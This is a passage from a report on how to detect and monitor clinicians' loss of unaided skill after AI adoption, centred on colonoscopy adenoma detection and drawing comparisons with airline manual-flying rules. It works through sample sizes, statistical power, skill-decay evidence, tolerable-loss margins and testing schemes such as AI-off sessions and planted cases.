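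After training, each trainee's final unaided score can serve as a personal baseline. If the AI-trained cohort's score falls from 64% to 62% over its first five years of work, the two-point drop is skill erosion, and the six-point shortfall from training is never-skilling. An employer who began measuring when the trainees were hired would find only the two-point drop.

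## How many cases and how many years a study needs

A study with good baselines and a control group can still miss a real decline if it covers too few cases, too few people or too short a time. Detection rates need large numbers because each colonoscopy gives only a yes-or-no result. Budzyń and colleagues worked from existing records and made no sample-size calculation, but anyone planning a new study can do one in a few lines of arithmetic.

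### Cases needed to detect a fall

The standard formula for comparing two proportions is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of colonoscopies in each period, p₁ is the ADR before and p₂ the ADR after. The 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which wrongly finds a change one time in 20 when there is none. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power. For the Polish fall from 28.4% to 22.4%:

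n = 7.85 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.06² ≈ 820

Smaller falls need far more cases, because halving the fall roughly quadruples the number.

| True fall from 28.4% | Unaided colonoscopies needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 280 |
| 6 points | 820 |
| 4 points | 1,900 |
| 3 points | 3,400 |
| 2 points | 7,800 |
| 1 point | 31,600 |

The Polish centres had 795 unaided colonoscopies before they introduced AI and 648 afterwards, which gave them about a 75% chance of detecting a six-point fall. Only unaided cases count towards these totals, so a hospital that switches its AI off one day in five would have to perform about 4,100 colonoscopies to collect 820 unaided ones.

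A study with a control group needs more cases because a difference-in-differences estimate combines four rates instead of two, each with its own chance error. Detecting a six-point effect takes about 1,700 colonoscopies in each group and period, or 6,800 in total, compared with 1,640 without a control group.

This calculation is easy to get wrong. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group, to detect a change from 30% to 35%. The formula gives about 1,370 per phase, so they may have split the requirement for one phase across two. With 688 per phase, the study had only about a 50% chance of detecting that change in each group.

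### Judging one endoscopist

A study with 100 unaided colonoscopies per endoscopist in each period can estimate the change in one endoscopist's adenoma detection rate (ADR) only to within about 12 percentage points. If the ADR falls from 28% to 22%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of about six.

MacKenzie, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Which is the better polyp detection metric*, calculated the chance of detecting a change in one endoscopist's adenoma detection rate from 26% to 36%. The chance was 20% with 50 colonoscopies per period, 61% with 200 and 94% with 500. The Polish endoscopists averaged 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the three months after AI was introduced. At that pace, collecting 200 would take about a year and a half, and a brief loss of skill might have ended by then.

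MacKenzie and colleagues recommend counting the adenomas found per colonoscopy. In their calculations, this raised power from 61% with ADR to 69% with 200 colonoscopies per period. But they assumed that adenomas are scattered among patients at random (a Poisson distribution). In the Polish data, the variance of the count was nearly three times what a Poisson distribution would give. With that variance, detecting the Polish fall from 0.54 to 0.43 adenomas per colonoscopy would take about 1,800 cases per period, more than twice as many as with ADR.

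Their other suggestion, shrinkage, is more useful for people with few cases. It pulls each person's rate towards the group's average, most strongly for those with the fewest cases. In their simulation of one year's colonoscopies, shrinkage combined with adjustment for patients' characteristics raised the correlation between an endoscopist's adenoma detection rate and true ability from 0.73 to 0.88. Shrinkage makes a lucky or unlucky run less misleading, but it also makes one person's real decline look smaller.

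### Significant results tend to be too large

Small studies miss real declines, and those that find one tend to overstate it. If the true fall in Poland was three points, the standard error of the measured difference would be about 2.3 points. The result would be statistically significant only if the estimated fall was about 4.6 points or more, which would happen about one time in four. The significant estimates would average about 6.0 points, which is twice the true fall and the same as Budzyń and colleagues reported.

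That match does not mean that the true fall was three points. An estimate of 6.0 is about 2.3 times as likely if the true fall was six points as if it was three. This is modest evidence for six, and someone who already thought a few months of AI use was very unlikely to cause a six-point fall could reasonably still favour three.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average factor by which significant estimates overstate the true effect the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error. It rises as power falls. In the Polish example it is 2.0 at 25% power and would be about 1.2 at 75%. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) gives 2.9 at 13% power. In Gelman and Carlin's extreme example, with 6% power, significant estimates were on average nearly ten times too large, and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

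The value of these calculations is disputed. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised that Gelman described them as mainly of rhetorical value and not a method he would use in practice, since the 2014 article recommended them both before and after data collection. They also require assuming a true effect. The exaggeration arises only when significance decides which results people hear about. If Budzyń and colleagues would have published whatever they found, their estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Nobody knows how many other hospitals compared their unaided ADR before and after introducing AI, saw no clear change and did not publish the result.

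*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes researchers who plan a confirmatory trial around an inflated first estimate, recruit too few patients and then conclude that the first result failed to replicate. A team that planned its study around the six-point fall in the Polish study would collect 820 colonoscopies per period. If the true fall was three points, the team would have a 28% chance of detecting it.

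It is safer to plan a study around the smallest loss that would matter, whatever earlier studies found. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an online experiment on reliance on AI assistants, the researchers set this loss before collecting data, at a difference of 0.30 standard deviations between people who had used AI and a control group. Detecting it required 695 participants across five conditions, or 139 in each. They used a one-sided test, which can detect only a decline. A two-sided test would have needed about 175 in each condition.

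### More cases or more clinicians

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists published objections to the Polish study, including that it covered only 19 endoscopists. The small number of doctors matters even though they performed well over a thousand unaided colonoscopies, because AI may affect some doctors much more than others. If a study happens to include several susceptible doctors, it will find a large average fall in skill, and adding more patients of the same doctors will not correct this.

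Let K be the number of clinicians and τ the standard deviation of their true individual changes. The variance of the average change is then approximately:

p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + τ²/K

The first two terms shrink as cases accumulate, while the third shrinks only with more clinicians. The Polish records contain too little data to estimate τ, so the values below are illustrative. They assume that all 19 endoscopists did the same number of procedures.

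| Assumed spread of individual changes (τ) | Standard error | 95% interval for the Polish change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 points | −10.5 to −1.6 |
| 5 points | 2.6 points | −11.1 to −1.0 |
| 10 points | 3.2 points | −12.4 to +0.3 |

With a spread of ten points, the Polish result would no longer be statistically significant. Unequal caseloads would widen the intervals further. The published regression apparently doesn't account for this spread, since its single random effect for each endoscopist lets doctors start at different levels but assumes that AI changed them all by the same amount.

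The 13 Norwegian endoscopists' individual changes between the first and last phases have a standard deviation of about seven points, calculated from the counts for each endoscopist. Chance alone would produce about the same spread, because some of them did few colonoscopies, so the Norwegian data give no sign that doctors truly differed. But 13 people are too few to rule out a true spread of several points. In Poland, the fall was larger among women endoscopists, which may reflect a real difference between doctors. This was one of several subgroup comparisons, however, so it could also be chance.

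The next table shows what it would take to detect a three-point fall with 80% power if τ is five points.

| Unaided cases per clinician in each period | Clinicians needed | Total cases in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 4,500 |
| 100 | 56 | 5,600 |
| 200 | 39 | 7,800 |
| 500 | 29 | 14,500 |

A study can reach the same power with fewer total cases by recruiting more clinicians and having each do fewer cases. With τ at ten points, a study of 20 endoscopists could not reliably detect a six-point fall, however many cases each one performed.

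A study needs even more cases when it compares one group of clinicians with another, as a trial that introduces AI site by site does. *Clustering in surgical trials* explains that patients of the same surgeon tend to have similar outcomes because that surgeon's skill and habits affect them all, so another patient of the same surgeon adds less information than a patient of a new surgeon would. Researchers measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ, and multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per surgeon. *Improvement in staff behavior during surgical procedures to prevent post-operative complications (ARIBO2)*, the protocol for a French trial in operating theatres, gives an example. To detect a fall in complications from 10% to 7%, the trial would have needed 2,706 patients if they could have been randomised individually. With 54.5 patients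 per surgeon and ρ at 0.05, the multiplier is 3.7, and the total rises to 9,945 patients and 183 surgeons.

Comparing clinicians with their own baselines removes the stable differences between them, so a before-and-after study avoids most of that multiplier. The rest comes from variation in how much each clinician changes.

### Detecting a slow decline

Lack of practice may lower a detection rate by a point a year, too little to notice from one year to the next. Fitting a straight line through several yearly measurements is more sensitive. The number of cases needed each year is:

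n = 7.85 × p(1 − p) / (b² × S)

Here b is the yearly change and S is the sum of the squared distances, in years, between each measurement and the midpoint of the study. Five yearly measurements fall at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 years from the midpoint, so S is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. Three measurements give an S of only 2. For a decline of one point a year from 28.4%:

| Yearly measurements | S | Unaided cases needed each year | Total cases |
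|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8,000 | 24,000 |
| 4 | 5 | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 17.5 | 900 | 5,500 |

These figures don't account for clustering, the variation between clinicians described above, so real studies would need more. They also hold only if the decline is steady and nothing else changes the rate from year to year, such as new equipment or a change in referrals. A control group would guard against such outside changes but would require many more cases.

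Most of the gain comes from the length of the study. Measuring only at the start and four years later would take about 2,000 cases each time, or 4,000 in all, half as many as five yearly measurements. But a hospital that did this would not see the decline until the rate had dropped four points, and could not tell a steady decline from a sudden one. The yearly measurements in between are worth the extra cases because they can reveal a faster decline early, before as much skill has been lost.

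### How quickly unused skills fade

How long a study needs to follow people depends on how fast skills fade without practice. The best-known meta-analysis, by Arthur and colleagues (1998), combined 178 results from people who learnt a task, stopped doing it and were tested later. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) gives those results and repeats the analysis for procedural skills only, meaning skills performed with the hands or body. The table gives the average change in standard deviations. Tatel's column covers accuracy in studies published up to 1998.

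| Time without use | Arthur and colleagues | Tatel, procedural skills |
|---|---|---|
| A week or less | −1.01 | −0.13 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | −0.75 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | −0.66 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | −0.71 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | −0.18 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | −1.12 |
| More than a year | −1.27 | −2.51 |

Neither column falls smoothly, partly because each row combines different tasks and people. There is also little evidence on long gaps, since only 21 of Arthur's 178 results came from gaps of more than 90 days, and Tatel's figure for 91 to 180 days comes from two results. The columns agree best that people lose a standard deviation or more after not using a skill for over six months, which is also the most useful finding for planning a study.

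Tatel then analysed 1,281 results from studies published up to 2022, treating time as continuous. In the fitted model, accuracy falls by 0.25 standard deviations almost as soon as practice stops, then by 0.08 for each month without use. Speed falls by 0.14 at first, then by 0.06 a month. The predicted loss of accuracy is 0.48 standard deviations after three months, 0.72 after six, 1.18 after a year and 2.12 after two. A loss of one standard deviation would put an average performer at about the 16th percentile of the group's original scores. A journal article on the research, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

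How fast people lose a skill depends heavily on the type of task. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, by 0.11 standard deviations a month. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found greater losses on tasks with heavier cognitive demands and on closed-loop tasks, which have a fixed beginning and end, such as checklists. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training and keyhole surgery skills after six to eight months, while dialysis catheter insertion skills last more than a year.

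Practice during the gap slows the loss, which matters for people who use AI for only part of their work. Tatel found that occasional chances to perform the task reduced the monthly loss of accuracy by 0.06 standard deviations. *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills* compared two randomly assigned groups on a suturing task. Both groups had a median score of 20 after training (lower is better). Six months later, those who kept practising at home scored 17 and those who did not scored 30, close to the 34 they had scored before training.

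Most of this research followed people who had recently learnt a skill and then stopped using it completely. An endoscopist with 27 years' experience who works with AI on alternate days will probably lose skill more slowly. Even the novices in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* retained about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year. Tatel's tasks also all involve movement, whereas much of the skill that AI replaces is noticing and judging.

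The rates can still guide the timing of tests. The early loss of 0.25 comes from people who had only just learnt a task, so it may not apply to experienced staff. Without it, skill that declined by 0.08 standard deviations a month would take about four months of complete disuse to fall by the 0.30 that *Designing Against Deskilling* planned for. If AI halved both a person's practice and the rate of loss, which is a guess, the same decline would take about eight months. A study that ends after three months, as the Polish one did, can therefore detect a changed habit but would probably miss skill lost through reduced practice. A reasonable schedule would test people within a month of the AI's arrival to catch changed habits, then every six months for two years, and then yearly while they keep using the AI.

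### Deciding in advance how much loss to tolerate

As in the Norwegian trial, a finding of "no significant decline" may not rule out a serious one, and this is more likely in smaller studies. *Real-world implementation of AI-assisted starting gonadotropin dosing in routine ovarian stimulation*, a 2026 study of AI in fertility treatment, found no detectable difference in live births. But it also reports that no margin was set in advance and that differences that would matter to patients could not be excluded.

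The remedy is to state the largest tolerable loss before collecting any data, then look at the whole confidence interval. Researchers can conclude that skill has held up only if the interval excludes a loss as large as the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. With a margin of three points, the possible results look like this:

| Result | 95% interval for the change in detection rate | Conclusion |
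|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists | −10.5 to −1.6 | Unaided detection fell, perhaps by more than the margin |
| Experienced Norwegian endoscopists | −5.2 to +2.4 | Inconclusive |
| Invented study A | −2.4 to +0.8 | Any loss is tolerable |
| Invented study B | −2.8 to −0.4 | Unaided detection fell, but tolerably |

A study needs many cases to rule out a loss of skill. If the true adenoma detection rate (ADR) without AI has stayed at 28.4%, ruling out a three-point drop with 80% power takes about 3,500 colonoscopies in each period, and ruling out a five-point drop takes about 1,300. If the true rate has fallen by one point, ruling out a three-point drop takes about 7,900 in each period, because the true drop is closer to three points.

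Choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm, but researchers often borrow a margin from earlier studies instead. *Development and validation of a distance-based training program*, a trial of remote resuscitation training for the public, used a margin of ten percentage points because earlier studies of clinical learning had treated 10 to 15 points as fair. *Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records* notes that its margin of half a point on a ten-question test had not been validated and that no uniform standard for such margins exists.

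Colonoscopy offers better grounds for a choice, because researchers have linked adenoma detection rates (ADR) to later cancer. If each point of ADR changes the risk of interval cancer by about 3%, a three-point loss would raise that risk by about 10% and a six-point loss by about 20%. The link may depend on the starting rate, however. Healio (2025) reports a Polish study by Pilonis and colleagues in which patients had less colorectal cancer when their doctor's ADR improved from below 26%, but not when it improved from a higher level. A drop from 45% to 42% may therefore matter less than a drop from 27% to 24%.

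A sensible plan would set both a floor, such as an ADR of 26%, and a maximum loss, and treat a breach of either as a reason to act. With only the floor, the Polish centre whose ADR fell from 39.7% to 27.6% would have passed. Pilonis and colleagues studied doctors who improved, and a fall that large could be the start of a longer decline.

The margin should also reflect how often people will have to work alone. If the AI is off for 2% of colonoscopies, a six-point loss in unaided ADR lowers the hospital's overall rate by about a tenth of a point. The same loss matters far more where the AI is often unavailable, or where staff need the skill to catch its mistakes. Hospitals should set the margin before they see the results, since a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough for any loss the study found to count as acceptable.

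## Testing unaided skill once AI is routine

Staff go on using the AI for years after a study of skill erosion ends, so an employer who wants to know whether they can still work without it has to keep testing them. No employer can test everything that people used to do unaided, and doctors disagree about which skills are worth testing.

### Which skills to keep

Van de Sande and colleagues describe endoscopists spending less effort scanning for polyps and more on work that the AI doesn't do, a change they compare to the arrival of calculators and autopilots. The case against preserving every skill starts from this shift in effort.

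Some skills also lapse because people need them less. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in the United States, says he once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic operations would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because better technology lets them deal with many complications without open surgery.

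The example is one surgeon's recollection, without figures, and surgeons do still sometimes have to switch to an open operation. It also may not apply to AI. Keyhole surgeons could let their skill at open surgery decline because they had gained another way to handle complications, but an endoscopist who stops noticing polyps has no other way to find the ones that the AI fails to mark.

One reason to preserve endoscopists' unaided skill is that AI can miss polyps. Suppose computer-aided detection (CADe) overlooks 10 of every 100 adenomas that come into view. An endoscopist who would notice 70% of those ten misses three. If that share falls to 50%, the endoscopist misses five, even though the AI performs as well as before. The AI can also be unavailable. In Tanner's article, Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, says, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

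A harder question is what to do as AI gets better at the task than people. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that doctors must still answer for treatment decisions, which means weighing each patient's circumstances and accepting risk. Diagnostic skill still matters even if doctors keep their judgement about treatment, because a doctor who can't tell when a diagnosis looks wrong is poorly placed to answer for the treatment based on it.

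However, as AI improves, human checks will catch fewer mistakes, and doctors who overrule the AI will be wrong more often. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, a position statement by the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, call it debatable whether AI that robustly outperforms people will still need some human involvement in the final decision. The answer may differ by task and will change over time, so an employer should review its list of protected skills whenever the AI changes.

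A workable way to decide whether to test an unaided skill is to consider how often the AI is absent or wrong, how much harm follows if the person can't cope, and whether people would have enough warning to relearn the skill. If a supplier gives six months' notice before withdrawing its product, staff have time to recover a skill that takes two months to rebuild, but a flight crew that suddenly loses its airspeed readings has no time to relearn how to fly without them.

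| Skill | AI or automation absent or wrong | Harm if people can't cope | Relearning time and warning | Reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing polyps without CADe | It misses some polyps in ordinary use | A cancer that doctors find late | Weeks to months, and nobody notices a missed polyp at the time | Test regularly |
| Flying without reliable airspeed | Very rarely | Loss of the aircraft | Far longer than the time available | Test in a simulator on a fixed schedule |
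| Opening the abdomen when a keyhole operation goes wrong | Rarely | Death or serious injury | Years, with minutes of warning | Keep the skill in a few surgeons who are always within reach |
| Routine accounting steps | Rarely | Delay and extra cost | Days, which is usually soon enough | Keep written instructions and don't test |

Skills that people seldom use, that prevent serious harm and that take a long time to rebuild need formal tests most. Frequent AI failures can make formal tests less necessary, because if the AI is off every week, people practise regularly and the organisation gets unaided results without arranging tests.

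### Ways to keep testing

The easiest method is to keep separate records of results with and without AI, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend. Equipment can log whether the AI was on for each case. The records show how well clinicians do with real patients, including in parts of the job that on-screen tests don't cover, such as opening the folds of the bowel.

The method fails when the AI is rarely off. Suppose a department's 20 endoscopists each do 300 colonoscopies a year, 6,000 in all, and the department has a full year of records from before the AI. Switching the AI off one day in ten gives it 600 unaided colonoscopies a year. With a starting adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 28.4%, that is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 5.5 percentage points. With the AI off one day in five, the department has the same chance of detecting a fall of about four points. Both detectable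 falls would be larger if some doctors lose much more skill than others.

Sessions with the AI switched off can serve as practice, as a test, or as both. In their letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend them for trainees, together with structured assessments and teaching on serrated polyps and early cancers. Doctors will know when the AI is off, because its boxes no longer appear on the screen. People who know they are being measured tend to try harder, so these sessions may show their best effort rather than their usual one.

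Extra effort distorts a comparison most when only one of the two measurements includes it. Suppose being watched adds three points to an endoscopist's ADR. If the baseline came from ordinary records and the later figure from announced AI-off sessions, the extra effort would hide a real loss of three points. The loss would show if both figures came from announced sessions. Frequent sessions also help, since few people can make a special effort every week.

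Each test session without AI is also practice, so a good result is easy to misread. Suppose a department runs monthly AI-off sessions and unaided scores hold steady for two years. A manager might conclude that the AI does no harm and cancel the sessions, when the sessions were what kept scores steady. It would be safer to stop them first for a few randomly chosen staff.

Simulators can test people on situations they seldom meet in ordinary work. The GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, notes that pilots can use them to train for situations that rarely occur or would be too dangerous in a real aircraft. Everyone can also face the same situation, so differences in scores don't come from differences in cases. Their weakness is that test events can be predictable. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of American airline training by the U.S. Department of Transportation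 Office of Inspector General, describes a NASA study that gave pilots abnormal events both in the scripted form common in training and in a less predictable form. The skills pilots had practised in training did not necessarily carry over to conditions closer to real flight.

Hidden test cases avoid both the special effort and the predictability. The tester slips recorded cases with known answers into ordinary work, and the reader doesn't know which they are. Since every planted case can contain something to find, a modest number is enough to measure one person's skill well. If a radiologist meets one planted cancer on each of 220 working days and catches 80% of them, the measured hit rate is accurate to within about five percentage points. The average Polish endoscopist's 34 unaided colonoscopies could not give nearly as precise an estimate.

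This works for images and documents but not for a live colonoscopy, because nobody can plant a polyp. Someone also has to intercept each planted case before it triggers a letter to a patient. Planted cases also change the work. In breast screening, fewer than one examination in 100 shows a cancer, so planting one in every 100 would more than double the number of cancers a reader sees, and people tend to catch a larger share of targets when targets are more common.

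When used with the AI off, none of these methods shows whether people catch the AI's mistakes. The British mammography readers who missed cancers that the AI had failed to mark did much better alone, so they would have passed a test without AI. *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training* (Lei, Marlicz and colleagues, 2026) suggests simulations in which the AI and the doctor disagree, to expose both too much trust and too little. Such a test has to include cases where the AI is right and the person's first opinion is wrong, because otherwise someone who always ignores the AI would get full marks.

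Recorded cases become more valuable once every site has AI and no comparison group is left, because they stay the same while the patients change.

### Switching off an AI that helps patients

Turning the AI off for a day can harm patients. How much is uncertain because, as Budzyń and colleagues note in their reply to the letters, randomised trials and observational studies disagree. Hospitals can't use that uncertainty to dismiss the harm for long, because if the AI adds nothing, there is little reason to use it on other days either.

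If the department with 6,000 colonoscopies a year turned its AI off one day in ten, about 30 more patients a year would go home with no adenoma found. This assumes that AI raises the ADR by five points, close to the gain in the US veterans' study.

To estimate the benefit, suppose that the sessions prevent a six-point loss of unaided skill. If the AI breaks down in 2% of colonoscopies, the preserved skill helps about seven patients a year. On these figures, preparing for breakdowns can't justify the AI-off days. They break even only if they also keep detection about 0.4 points higher in colonoscopies done with AI, where the doctor's vigilance still matters. That is a small effect, and the Polish detection rate with AI was three points below the autumn rate, but nobody has shown that AI-off days keep detection higher.

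A hospital can reduce the cost in several ways:

- It can use recorded cases and simulators wherever they test the skill well enough, since no patient then goes without the AI. That covers recognising a polyp on the screen but not the handling of the instrument.
- It can keep AI-off colonoscopies for the handling skills and tell patients about them in advance.
- It can record AI-off colonoscopies and run CADe on the video the same day. If the AI marks a polyp that the doctor passed over, the hospital can call the patient back. This also gives a direct count of visible polyps the doctor missed, although some patients would need a second procedure.
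- For X-rays and other images, readers can record an opinion alone and then look at the AI's marks before they decide. The patient loses nothing, but expecting help can narrow the reader's own search, as in Du-Crow and colleagues' experiment.

Airlines face a similar question when pilots practise hand-flying with passengers on board. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on airline training, recommended that airlines formally assess the risks of practising manual handling on ordinary flights and base their policies on the result. A hospital could do the same before it schedules days without AI. The comparison has limits, because a second pilot watches the first and the crew can switch the autopilot back on in seconds, while nobody in an endoscopy room knows when the doctor has just missed a polyp.

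### How airlines test manual flying

Aviation has had decades to build a system for maintaining pilots' unaided skill. In the United States, the system combines a minimum amount of recent practice, regular simulator checks and advice on flying by hand.

The American recent-experience rule requires an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. A pilot who falls short must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, in the aircraft or a suitable simulator, before returning to normal duty. The rule is easy to enforce, but the minimum is low. The long-haul first officers in Haslbeck and Hoermann's European study averaged about seven landings in 90 days, more than twice that minimum, yet long-haul pilots flew less precisely than short-haul ones. The rule also doesn't measure how well pilots fly their take-offs and landings.

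Under the standard rules, airline captains take a proficiency check at least once a year, and in between they take either a second check or a simulator course. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots in manually flown exercises, including slow flight, full arrivals and departures, recovery from a bounced landing, and loss of reliable airspeed. In Casner's study, that last failure led to a stall warning for 15 of the 16 pilots.

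The FAA's advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) notes that such checks may not reveal pilots' skill outside the required hand-flown exercises, because pilots know many of these exercises well and repeat them often. It recommends adding unexpected situations, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. It also recommends that airlines test cognitive skills as well as handling, because accident and incident reports show a pattern of manual-flying errors that stem from weak cognitive skills in abnormal situations.

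For ordinary flights, the circular recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand, at times for a whole departure or arrival and potentially for an entire flight. It advises captains to decide case by case, considering weather, traffic, fatigue and the condition of the aircraft. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. That caution is fair because no study has established how much practice is enough. But without a quota, an airline needs another way to check whether its pilots practise at all.

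The Inspector General's audit suggests that many airlines did not find out how much their pilots used automation. Of the nine airlines auditors visited between 2014 and 2015, chosen at random from 81, only two analysed data on autopilot use. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time but had no industry-wide analysis to confirm it. None of the nine airlines specified how much time pilots had to spend on manual flying in their initial simulator training.

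Two of the airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of them told its pilots to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, but its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such places. The policy allowed practice but left pilots almost no opportunity for it. A hospital that allows work without AI only on quiet days with straightforward patients could likewise leave its clinicians with little practice.

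Graded checks did not necessarily show how well pilots flew by hand, because the rules let them use varying levels of automation. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes, so the pressure of being watched led them to avoid manual flying.

The audit recommended that the FAA develop metrics for pilot monitoring, which means watching what the automation and the other pilot are doing, and standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual training. The FAA accepted the recommendation on manual training but responded mainly by citing its new training rule. It rejected metrics as the basis for monitoring training and offered to define pilots' duties instead. Congress then passed the *FAA Extension, Safety, and Security Act of 2016*. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, the law requires the FAA to develop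 a process for verifying that airlines train pilots to control the flight path without the autopilot, as well as metrics or measurable tasks for monitoring.

Several of these findings predate the 2019 training requirements, so they don't show what airlines measure today. A later audit by the same office, *FAA Has Opportunities To Better Inform International Pilot Training for Boeing Aircraft* (2022), surveyed aviation authorities abroad. Of the 29 that answered, 22 required airlines to have a policy on managing automation, while the FAA did not. The auditors left a review of the FAA's training requirements for American airlines to a future audit. The FAA published its circular four months later and still lists it as active, but the circular states that it does not have the force of law. An earlier FAA safety alert on manual flying likewise urges airlines to put its advice into their policies,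 training and proficiency checks.

Aviation therefore offers hospitals a better model for requiring practice than for measuring skill. Pilots who don't meet its minimum for recent experience can't fly. But its guidance on hand-flying depends on airlines to act, and most airlines in the audit could not say how much their pilots flew by hand.

### What medicine does now

The ESGE curriculum, which appeared online in December 2025, is endoscopy's closest equivalent to the FAA's circular. Each of its six statements needed at least 80% agreement among the experts who voted. The statements rest on expert opinion because the taskforce found no prospective studies to grade. One, with 97% agreement, is that endoscopists should learn not to rely exclusively on AI for clinical decisions. Another, with 92%, is that hospitals should monitor measures such as ADR before, during and after they introduce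 AI.

Monitoring of that kind can catch an AI that makes care worse, but a hospital that always has its AI on could fully comply with the statement and never learn how well its doctors perform without it. In the explanatory text, Mori and colleagues go further, writing that a washout period (time without the AI) might be needed to judge its influence on endoscopists' ability, and that hospitals may consider removing an AI if they see unwanted consequences. They do not specify how long the washout should last or how large a loss should trigger removal. They also write that ESGE's statements are not rules and do not set a legal standard of care.

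None of the curriculum's six statements calls for AI-off sessions, although Kopylov, one of its authors, co-wrote the letter asking for them. The curriculum also makes no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI or learn the basics first, because the evidence is too thin. Lei and colleagues would not withhold AI from trainees. They compare it to the scope guide, a display that helps the doctor steer the instrument, and say that trainees who learn with one can adapt when it is absent. Testing AI-trained endoscopists with the AI off would show whether this analogy holds.

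Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reported in October that hospitals are also adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement as they introduce AI. A month earlier, Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reported that Banner Health, an American hospital system, examines every AI tool before trainees can use it. Its president of academic delivery warns that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills.

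Vetting AI tools before trainees use them addresses never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill, more than the erosion of existing skill. A hospital can judge its safeguards only by how well its doctors perform without AI.

### Results that should prompt action

A department that has set its largest tolerable loss can watch for it continuously with a cumulative sum chart instead of waiting for an annual comparison. The chart uses the department's own baseline as the acceptable rate and the baseline minus the tolerable loss as the unacceptable one. If those rates are 28.4% and 22.4%, with a 10% risk of error each way, the chart would need about 190 unaided colonoscopies, on average, to signal a true fall of six points. The department with 600 a year would reach that number in about four months. The chart would give a false alarm about one time in ten, so the first response to a signal should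 be a closer look at the data.

What to do next depends on which results have moved.

| Result | Likely reason | Response | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided results on patients fall, but scores on recorded cases hold | Different patients, heavier workload or less careful inspection | Check case mix and inspection times first | The department's quality lead |
| Both fall, then recover within weeks of working without AI | A changed habit | Schedule more AI-off work and tell staff why | The head of department |
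| Both fall and stay down | Lost practice | Retrain, then test again | The hospital, which has to pay for the time |
| Unaided scores hold, but staff accept wrong advice from the AI | Automation bias | Change the alerts or the training in how to use them | The hospital and the AI's supplier |
| Results with AI drop below the level before AI | The AI no longer makes up for what staff have lost, or patients have changed | If the patients are comparable, switch the AI off while someone finds the cause | Hospital management |
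| Unaided results fall at many hospitals at once | A shared cause, such as a common product or a change in training | Revise training requirements or the terms on which the AI is approved | Professional societies and regulators |

Most doctors do too few unaided cases for an ADR to measure one person's skill well, so scores on recorded cases are a better basis for assessing individuals. A doctor who scores badly should take a second test before any retraining, so that nobody mistakes regression to the mean for a benefit of the retraining.

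Employers also have to decide who sees the scores. If people can lose their jobs over a poor result, they have the same reason to avoid unaided work as the pilots who used the autopilot. A hospital could give individual scores only to the doctor and a trainer, and report departmental averages to managers. It would need an exception for doctors who score below a set minimum, who could not work without AI or supervision until they passed a retest. The recent-experience rule for pilots works much the same way, and most pilots who fall short of it requalify with a few supervised landings.

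Testing also depends on equipment makers. Separate records require devices that log when the AI was on, and random AI-off days require a schedule that the doctor can't override. The Polish centres' equipment could already follow such a schedule. Hospitals can ask for both features when they buy the system.
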